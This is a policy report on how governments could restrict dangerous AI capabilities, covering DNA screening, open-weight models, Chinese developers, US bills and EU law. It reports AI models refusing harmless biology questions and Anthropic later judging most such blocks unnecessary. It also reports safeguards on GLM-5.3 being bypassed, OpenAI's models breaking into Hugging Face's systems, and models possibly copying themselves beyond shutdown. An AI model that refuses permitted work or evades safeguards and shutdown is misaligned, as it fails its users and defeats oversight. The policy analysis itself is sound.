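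Anthropic found the CB-2 decision harder for the earlier Mythos 5, which it judged could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" without safeguards. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned in October 2026 that AI could change the biological threat, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). The article also reports that models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute had improved at biology questions but still struggled with a complete design task.

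A company's voluntary safeguards can lapse without the public knowing. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its biological classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). A law could require companies to test that their safeguards are running and to report any failure promptly.

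### Where a rule could act

| Point of control | Whom it can stop | What it misses | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards in general models | Novices who need explanations | Models without safeguards, and experts who need little help | Biologists whose questions resemble dangerous ones |
| Approved access for researchers | People with no legitimate work to show | Insiders and stolen accounts | Small laboratories |
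| Controls on design tools | People who want to create or alter a sequence | Tools that anyone can already download | Academics who build and share tools |
| Checks on DNA orders | Buyers of dangerous DNA, whichever model they used | Sellers that do not check, and machines in private hands | DNA companies and customers with unusual orders |

Controls on the most hazardous training data, such as the Biosecurity Data Levels, would act earlier than any of these.

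If safeguards stop 80 percent of attempts and DNA companies stop 90 percent of the rest, only 2 percent get through. But a respected virologist who decided to do harm might pass both checks, because both rely partly on credentials.

Checks on DNA orders apply no matter which AI model a person used or whether it had safeguards. They also cover few companies and affect few people outside biology. The case for strict limits on general models is therefore strongest while these checks remain incomplete.

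### How companies screen DNA orders

Biologists routinely order synthetic DNA from companies that make it to a customer's specification. A careful company makes two checks before it ships.

The customer check establishes who is ordering, where they work and whether they have a legitimate use for the material. In the sequence check, software compares the order with a database of "sequences of concern", such as genes that help a pathogen cause disease. If it finds a match, a trained employee decides whether the sequence is dangerous, since harmless organisms share many genes with harmful ones. The company may then ask the customer for evidence of biosafety approval, refuse the order or report it to the authorities.

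Many large companies have screened orders voluntarily since 2009, when several of them formed an industry consortium. But the checks have four main gaps:

- Some companies do not screen, and they can charge less because they avoid the cost.
- A customer can divide an order among several companies, none of which sees the whole.
- AI tools can redesign a protein so that it may work the same way but no longer resembles the entry in the database.
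- Laboratories can buy benchtop machines that make DNA on site, so no outside company sees the sequence.

Chan and colleagues describe a test in which existing software missed many AI-redesigned proteins. The researchers who ran the test warned the software's makers before publishing, and updated versions detected far more. Warning the makers first is a good way to handle such findings, although the software will need further updates as design tools improve.

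For the other gaps, Chan and colleagues recommend that companies share records of suspicious orders and that manufacturers build tamper-resistant screening into benchtop machines. Exchanging complete sequences would expose customers' commercial secrets. The SecureDNA system avoids part of that problem by checking an order against a hazard database without revealing the order to the database's operator or the database to the company.

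### The rules in late 2026

The United States has no general law requiring DNA companies to screen. In 2024 the Biden administration published a framework under which researchers with federal funding would buy only from companies that screen. The framework would not have covered private buyers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. In September 2026 Gounder still listed DNA screening among the gaps in American rules.

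The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in early 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to require companies to check both customers and sequences. A narrower bill, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, would have the government's standards agency support technical standards for screening. These would help companies agree on what to look for but would not require them to screen. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on January 3, 2027.

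The Biotech Act that the European Commission proposed in December 2025 would require companies that sell synthetic DNA of concern to screen their customers and orders. The proposal also covers benchtop machines. The European Parliament and the member governments must agree on a text before it becomes law. Britain published screening guidance in October 2024 that covers DNA companies and makers of benchtop machines, but it is voluntary.

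A law in one large market would also help in other countries, because DNA companies sell internationally and may prefer a single procedure for all customers. It would not affect a company that sells only in countries without such a law.

### What the Biological Weapons Convention forbids

Nearly 190 countries are parties to the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975. They promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The ban also covers weapons and equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in war.

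The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents based on their purpose, whatever their origin or method of production, so it already covers agents designed with AI. It does not ban a model or dataset that could help design one. Each party must also take measures to "prohibit and prevent" forbidden work on its territory. A government could cite that duty as a reason to require screening of DNA orders, though the convention does not mention screening.

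The convention has no inspectors, and its support office has only a few staff, compared with about 500 at the organisation for the chemical weapons treaty. The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. A party that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia, China, the United States, Britain and France can each veto action.

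Verification is harder in biology for technical reasons too. A weapons maker doesn't need a large stockpile, because a small sample can grow into a large one within days. The equipment used to make biological weapons also produces vaccines, and a laboratory can destroy its samples before inspectors arrive. Negotiators spent years on an inspection protocol, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch violators and could expose the secrets of companies and defence laboratories.

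The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group in December 2022 to consider compliance and verification again. In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to build an AI system for verifying compliance with the convention. AI could help analysts compare scientific papers, purchases and satellite images, but they would still need access to a suspicious building to learn what it was for.

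### What the limits cost biologists

Biologists have documented AI models refusing questions that have little to do with weapons. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) reports that Claude Opus refused test questions about the structure of DNA and the meaning of "k-mer", a basic term for a short stretch of genetic sequence, but freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses in the same week.

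In September 2026 that researcher and a molecular biologist at the University of Birmingham asked several models about a method for finding infections in patients' samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 and four leading open-weight models all answered, and the biologist scored the best open-weight answers at 85 percent. The test shows that a refusal can hinder medical work without keeping the information from anyone, but it used one question and one judge, so it can't establish how often models refuse.

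Anthropic has acknowledged the problem, and in August it cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocks by about 85 percent, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. By the company's revised standard, then, most of the earlier blocks had been unnecessary. Anthropic kept its limits on virology and toxicology, and said that even after the change Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, because it passed dual-use requests to a weaker model.

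Regulators could reduce such errors by measuring them. *BioTIER* (2026), a set of test questions for biology safeguards, includes questions that a model should refuse and harmless questions close to the boundary. A rule could limit how often a model answers the first kind and how often it refuses the second, with separate results for fields such as vaccine research and diagnosis.

Approved access, such as OpenAI's for GPT-Rosalind, can restore much of the capability that general safeguards remove, but only for people who already have that access. If cases double every five days, a laboratory that waits two weeks for approval starts work with about seven times as many cases as when it applied. To avoid this delay, developers and governments would have to approve public health laboratories and vaccine researchers before an outbreak, including laboratories in poorer countries where one may begin.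 They could also keep staff on call to correct wrongful refusals within hours.

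## Do limits survive open-weight models and foreign developers?

Limits on uses and customers work only while the provider keeps the weights, and even sharing them with approved people is risky. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted the weights online.

### What still works after release

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer update filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the model down (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). The Chinese developer Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and removing its safeguards takes a few thousand dollars of computing, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). Licence terms offer little protection because attackers ignore them.

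Data filtering lasts longer, although someone with the missing data can undo it. Developers can also weaken an ability after training. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, measured how well its Kimi K3.1 Pro could write working exploits and deliberately reduced that ability before publishing the weights (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Even so, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the model did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 at attacking three simulated networks. One possible reason is that attackers can often get into a network without a new exploit.

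A legislature could make developers liable for harm that a published model foreseeably helps someone cause. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products sold after December 9, 2026. It covers software but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Victims would have to prove that the model contributed to the harm. They would also struggle to collect damages from a developer with no assets in their country, so liability would mostly affect large companies that do business there.

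Governments can also control other things an attacker needs. Checks on DNA orders apply whichever model a person used, and attackers can't exploit a software flaw once it has been patched. Large models also need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, which would fill about 20 data-centre chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each. Most people would have to rent those chips from a cloud company, which could check who they are. But GLM-5.3, with 320 billion parameters, would fit on three such chips. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year.

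### Rules on releasing weights

No known law in the United States, the European Union or China specifically requires government permission to publish a model's weights. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce serious risks, even if they publish the weights.

American export rules generally do not apply to technology that its owner has made public. A developer may therefore need a licence to let foreigners use a model through an API, as Anthropic did in June, but probably does not need one to publish the model's weights.

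China's 2023 interim rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in China. They exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public there, so they do not directly control the release of weights abroad. State policy has encouraged release. The House committee quotes an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". But the committee cites reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. Some developers' new licences also require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

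### How far behind are open models?

Researchers usually measure how far open models trail closed ones by finding the first closed model that scored as well as a new open one, then counting the time between the two releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index that puts models from different years on one scale. Epoch AI uses its own index, which combines many tests.

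Two other comparisons cover only cyber ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a cyber version of Epoch AI's index.

| Ability | Measurement | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Overall | Raschka, December 2026 | 64 days at release, 93 days by December 3 |
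| Cyber | AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber | Barry, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Cyber | AISI, December 2026 | About 5 months |

Raschka's two figures both refer to Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model that matched the closed model Claude Fable 5.1. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, ending Fable 5.1's lead after 64 days. No better open model had appeared by December 3, 93 days after Fable 5.1's release.

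Tech Jack Solutions reports that Epoch AI measured an average gap of 8 points on its index, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11. In October 2025, Epoch AI had measured a gap of about three months, so the overall gap had widened slightly.

All these figures are uncertain. A LessWrong post, *how far behind are open models*, found that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones, perhaps because developers train for the public tests. A measured gap of four months could therefore really be seven or eight. But testers often run Chinese models through third-party services that may perform worse than the developer's own, which would make the gap look larger than it is. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it did not tune its setup for them.

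An average can also hide large differences between skills. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind overall when its weights came out. But it scored 32.2 percent on a test of building exploits, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

No comparable estimate in months is available for biology. Zhang cites OpenAI's August 2025 tests, in which the company's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below a closed frontier model on practical laboratory knowledge. Other leading open models did about as well. The result is more than a year old and comes from written questions, but it suggests the gap in biology was already small.

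### How much time a limit buys

Suppose that open models match a restricted ability after L months, and that defenders need P months to prepare for it:

Months of protection = L − P

If defenders need four months to prepare and attackers can download a similar model after seven, the defences are ready three months early. If attackers can download one after only two months, they have the ability for two months before the defences are ready. The limit still helps, because without it defenders would have been exposed for all four months.

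The calculation assumes that defenders can use the restricted model from the first day. If they get access halfway through a seven-month gap, they have 3.5 months instead of seven, and the result falls from 3 to −0.5. A limit that shuts out defenders as well as attackers, as the June order did to foreign companies, gives those defenders no head start.

Defenders can also shorten P. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could attack recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by studying fixes that the browser's maker had published but not yet delivered to users. Delivering fixes sooner after publication would remove much of that danger.

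A temporary limit is worthwhile when defenders use the time for work that lasts, such as repairing widely used software, and when few legitimate users lose access. It achieves much less when preparation takes years. If a country needs 36 months to introduce DNA screening and build up vaccine capacity, a five-month gap before open models catch up still leaves it exposed for 31 months. Limits on dangerous biology therefore need to keep dangerous capabilities out of open models for much longer than the current gap.

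### Chinese models and their safeguards

*Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release formidable models with open weights. On August 14, the Chinese developer Z.ai warned that its GLM-5.3 model was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai tested the model with vetted security partners, then published the weights under the MIT licence, which allows any use.

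The delay set a useful precedent, but two weeks is much less time than organisations usually take to patch serious flaws. The safeguards were also weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past them in 64 to 100 percent of attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the Commerce Department's CAISI tested the model's predecessor, GLM-5.2, in July and found that people who run it on their own computers can circumvent its safeguards. CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date.

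Z.ai writes in its *GLM-5.3* model card that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that its cyber ability grew faster than expected during later training. A rule requiring review only for new pre-training runs would have missed this change. Because the weights of GLM-5.2 were already public, another group with enough computing power could have tried similar training without telling anyone.

### American companies that use Chinese models

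In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint investigation of Chinese open-weight models. They found that American companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best closed ones. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and lists customer assistance, coding and inventory among the uses.

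The committees compare the models to telephone network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which the United States later set up a $5 billion programme to remove. A model is harder to trace than a radio mast because a company can download, alter and rename it, and build it into another product. The committees also warn that a model may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss.

These are mainly arguments about dependence and hidden flaws. Barring American companies from using GLM-5.3 would not keep it from criminals, who could still download it. The committees' proposal to build a competitive American alternative would reduce dependence but also add to the supply of capable open models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill already advancing in Congress that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of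 Chinese ones.

### Copying and theft

A developer can also lose control of a model's abilities without publishing anything, because distillation needs only the model's answers. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting 16 million exchanges with its models. At an assumed 1,000 tokens per exchange and $25 per million tokens, those exchanges would cost about $400,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model.

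It is unclear how much of China's progress comes from copying. The House committees attribute much of it to abilities extracted from American models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected GLM-5.2 was a copy of two American models. The model's developer, Z.ai, did not respond to Axios' request for comment.

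Copying cannot be the whole explanation, though. A security researcher's post, *chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*, reports that GLM-5.1 beat Claude Opus 4.6, its alleged source, at finding and exploiting known flaws. By Anthropic's own account, GLM-5.3 also came close to Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use. Z.ai could have learned from other American models, but it must also have done a good job of training its own.

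If a developer offers its model's strongest abilities only to vetted customers, people trying to copy the model have less output to collect. Penalties may deter some companies, but they cannot undo the public release of a copied model's weights.

Theft of the weights is worse, because the thief gets the full model immediately and can remove its safeguards. In 2024, researchers at RAND described 38 ways to steal weights from a developer. Developers can slow a thief by capping how fast data leaves their networks. Copying 2.8 terabytes takes about six hours at 1 gigabit per second but 26 days at 10 megabits per second, which gives security staff time to notice. A government that stole a model would probably keep it secret, so defenders might not know that their head start had ended.

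### Should governments restrict open release?

Supporters of restriction want developers to withhold the most dangerous weights, because nobody can undo a release. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit, as saying the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Papadatos argues that hospitals can't adapt as fast as ransomware gangs, which can change their tactics in a week. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August about open models whose cyber skills nearly match those of frontier models, though OpenAI profits when customers can't get a similar model for free.

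*Beyond the binary*, from the European think tank CFG, instead proposes releasing models in stages, with more openness as developers demonstrate more safety. Government institutes would set the risk thresholds and test methods. A developer might first offer a model through an API, then give the weights to vetted researchers, and publish them only after testing. One difficulty is that tests can show a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. There must also be a real option to stop, since otherwise the stages only postpone full release.

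Defenders of openness answer that security teams need these models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Open models are also cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $6.12 per task for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6.

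Independence matters most to countries that have no frontier developer. A government that runs a downloaded model on its own computers cannot suddenly lose access to it, which happened to Fable 5's customers in June. It can also avoid relying on a Chinese company's servers, although it still has to trust how the model was trained.

The security argument has become harder to make since October, when researchers disclosed a wave of critical software flaws. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) reconsiders the question in light of these flaws. Lambert thinks the strain on emergency responders may be a sign that the system is working, as more people help repair software.

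A restriction by the United States alone would achieve little now. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on December 3, about three months further behind than China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. An American ban would have removed Ergo and left the stronger Chinese model available to everyone. A ban would make more sense for an ability that no open model has yet, but it would help only until a foreign developer caught up.

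### What an agreement would need

If Chinese developers had also withheld their best models, the gap on December 3 could have been up to 177 days instead of 93. If American developers had withheld theirs too, the gap would have depended on developers elsewhere, such as France's Mistral. An agreement therefore needs the United States and China first, and would have to add other countries as their developers improved.

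The parties would have to agree on which abilities make a model too dangerous to publish and on how to test for them. They could start with a few abilities that threaten all of them, such as substantial help with making a pandemic virus. Agreeing on cyber abilities would be harder, because both governments use them for spying. As a modest first step, the parties could warn each other before a dangerous release and delay it long enough for defenders to prepare.

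Limits on publishing model weights would be easier to verify in one respect than limits on autonomous weapons, because violations would be public. Testers could examine a published model the same day, without access to the developer's laboratory or secrets. However, a government could secretly pass weights to an ally or a criminal group, or let someone publish them anonymously and deny responsibility.

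China would also need a reason to stop releasing open models, which win its companies foreign users. It might ask for access to advanced American chips in return. Its reported interest in restricting overseas access to its models suggests that it may come to want limits for its own reasons.

The United States and China have not yet agreed on limits for AI models. Their officials held their first formal talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024 but announced no joint commitments. The Biden-Xi statement on nuclear weapons that November did not restrict any company's model.

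Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States, China and France, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The UK Prime Minister's Office announced the plan on November 30, 2026, in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The plan doesn't list the release of weights, but independent checks could include testing a model before its developer publishes it. The G20 works by consensus and cannot enforce its decisions, so each government would still have to bind its own developers by law.

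## Who has the power to impose limits, and how long would it take?

Congress could give American officials clear authority to block a dangerous model, but it has not done so. The president therefore relies on older laws, such as the export-control law used for the June order. Three states have passed their own laws, which mostly require disclosure. The European Union has been able to order a model off its market since August 2026. Britain promised a law in 2024 but has not introduced one.

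### The bills in Congress

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's cyber abilities had motivated her to support the draft. On July 23 the two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same day, shortly after the news that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

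Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were meanwhile negotiating their own bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The senators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced a testing bill in September 2025.

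| Bill | Trigger | What the government could do | Check on the power | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use | Orders expire; hearing, then federal court | Up to $10 million a day; prison for wilful violations |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Certain emergencies, including loss of control | Order a company to limit a model or shut it down | Homeland Security must consult two other agencies | Up to $20 million a day |
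| Senate draft | Officials judge an advanced model unsafe | Block its release | Challenge in federal court | No published text |
| Hawley-Blumenthal | Planned release of a model above 10^26 operations | Require testing by the Energy Department | Programme ends after seven years unless Congress renews it | At least $1 million a day |

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would bar developers from releasing a model if they refused to take part in testing, but not if the model did badly in the tests.

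The Kill Switch Act would also make developers prepare for an emergency. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports fines of up to $2 million a day for a company that cannot shut its model down. A developer can easily shut down a model it serves through an API, as Anthropic showed in June. Shutting a model down is much harder if someone has stolen the weights or the model has copied itself to another computer, and impossible if the developer has published the weights.

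### How an emergency order would work

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by helping with a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. Under the July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an order would go through these steps:

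1. The commerce secretary decides provisionally that the risk is imminent. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time.
2. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, and lasts up to 45 days.
3. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The secretary then has 30 days to decide, and must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
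4. The secretary can issue a final order with written findings. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.
5. The developer can challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington.

A provisional order and one final order could together last 135 days. Orders could apply to particular users, uses or means of access, so the secretary could limit a model's help with virology to vetted laboratories and leave everything else available. The secretary would have to publish final orders and send Congress a copy of every order within three days, neither of which happened with the June order.

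The procedure has weaknesses. The secretary can choose the hearing officer, and courts can review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaces it. The secretary must prepare a technical assessment before a final order only if the department has already published test methods, so the department has a reason not to publish any.

The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But an official could give a different reason, such as foreign espionage. Lutnick gave no reason in June, so a court would have had to decide whether the bill applied to his letter.

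### After the November elections

By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety stalled later that month (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Senator Mark Warner explained the delay by saying, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment" (Stanciuc 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

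Democrats will control Congress from January 2027. Every bill that has not passed by January 3 will lapse, so sponsors will have to introduce their bills again. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three proposals that are likely starting points:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
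- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government testers inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast models' capabilities grow.

All three proposals would let the government block dangerous models. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy. She and two Democrats announced its outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

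Even if Democrats win both chambers, they may be unable to pass these bills alone, because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described President Trump as still opposed to regulation. His administration has since moved somewhat towards it. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. A later president could drop that requirement without Congress's approval.

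### What the state laws require

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report serious risks and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

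New York's RAISE Act shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours, and Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits starting in 2028. Both laws take effect in January.

None of the three laws lets the state block a model or limits what customers may do with one. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law omits this ban. These laws can still restrict a developer indirectly. If a company promises in its framework to withhold a model that reaches a certain level of ability, California can fine it for breaking the promise, although the company can avoid that by promising less.

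California may soon go further. On November 18, Governor Gavin Newsom's office released recommendations for mandatory state safety standards. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* notes that the recommendations would also allow emergency shutdowns but do not define what would trigger one.

### The fight over federal override

Congress can override state laws, a power called preemption. Developers want one set of rules, and many Republicans want to keep California from setting policy for the country. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called that ban "too blunt", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

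Later proposals were narrower. The June 2026 draft would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The July FRONTIER Act dropped the time limit but covered only catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still have regulated how people use AI, protected children and set rules for their own agencies.

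In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters defended the July bill as an alternative to rules that differ across fifty states. Differing rules are a reasonable concern, though a less pressing one while the three state laws use the same compute and revenue figures. But a single standard would prevent states from responding if Congress set a weak one and then failed to update it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique of the July bill, also notes that the bill left out the June draft's protections for whistleblowers, although it would have let anyone report incidents confidentially.

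By December none of the three leading bills overrode stronger state laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order cannot cancel those laws, so the task force would need a court to strike them down.

### The European Union and Britain

The EU's AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply on August 2, 2025. For models already on the market by then, developers have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

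On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a developer that does not comply up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can challenge these decisions in the EU's courts. The Commission already has a version of the power that Congress is debating, although it cannot stop a model's development or its use outside Europe.

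Britain's government announced in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate on the most powerful models, but ministers then postponed the bill several times. A parliamentary committee called for a bill in September 2026, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute therefore still tests models with the developers' agreement and cannot order a company to delay a release.

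### Is licensing a model a restraint on speech?

A prior restraint is a government order that stops speech before anyone has heard it. American courts presume that such orders violate the First Amendment. If releasing a model counts as speech, a law that requires government permission beforehand would be very hard to defend.

The closest precedent concerns encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, needed a licence to publish the source code of an encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals court panel ruled that the code was speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. It also ruled that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, because officials had almost unlimited discretion and Bernstein could not get a prompt court review. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before a new ruling.

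In 2001, another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did and not what it expressed. Courts are more willing to uphold such rules, provided that they serve an important interest and restrict no more speech than necessary.

Model weights fit neither case exactly. Nobody can read billions of numbers as a programmer reads source code, and people download them mainly to run the model. But the First Amendment protects music, even though nobody can read the numbers in a music file either. Researchers also publish weights so that others can study them.

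A model's outputs look more like ordinary speech, and people have a right to receive information as well as to express it. But it is unclear who is speaking, because the developer doesn't choose each answer and the user doesn't know what the answer will be. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's words were speech.

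The reason for an order could therefore matter a great deal. The government would have a stronger legal case for restricting a model because it can break into networks by itself than because it explains virology too well, since the second reason concerns what people read. But the law does not protect all instructions. In 1997 an appeals court let a lawsuit proceed against the publisher of a manual for contract killers, which had conceded for the purposes of the case that it intended to help murderers.

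The government's legal position is weakest on open weights, where stopping a release matters most. An order against publishing weights resembles the one against Bernstein, whereas an order that stops a company from running a service resembles product regulation.

Good procedure would help any licensing law survive a court challenge. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and get a prompt decision from a court. If the same standard applied to models, the FRONTIER Act's 45 days without ordinary court review would be vulnerable. The MONITOR Act would be more vulnerable, because it would require approval for every advanced model, including those that nobody has found dangerous.

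### Who supports a blocking power?

Some developers now want the government to have such a power, within limits. Anthropic reportedly gave lawmakers a draft bill that would confine government action to imminent, catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Critics accused it of letting technology companies decide how many deaths are acceptable, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). The dispute is over a threshold of 50 people, which California's law and the FRONTIER Act also use. Officials can act on the risk alone under such a threshold, without waiting for 50 deaths, but it would exclude a model likely to help cause many smaller attacks.

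Safety groups want more than emergency powers. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, joined other organisations in a letter asking the Senate for mandatory standards written by the government, independent audits and no override of stronger state laws (ARI, 2026). Its president also praised the Kill Switch Act. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on auditing AI, called the July FRONTIER Act "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" but wanted improvements, according to Capitol Releases.

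Senator Bernie Sanders has gone further, proposing a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence and a new cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

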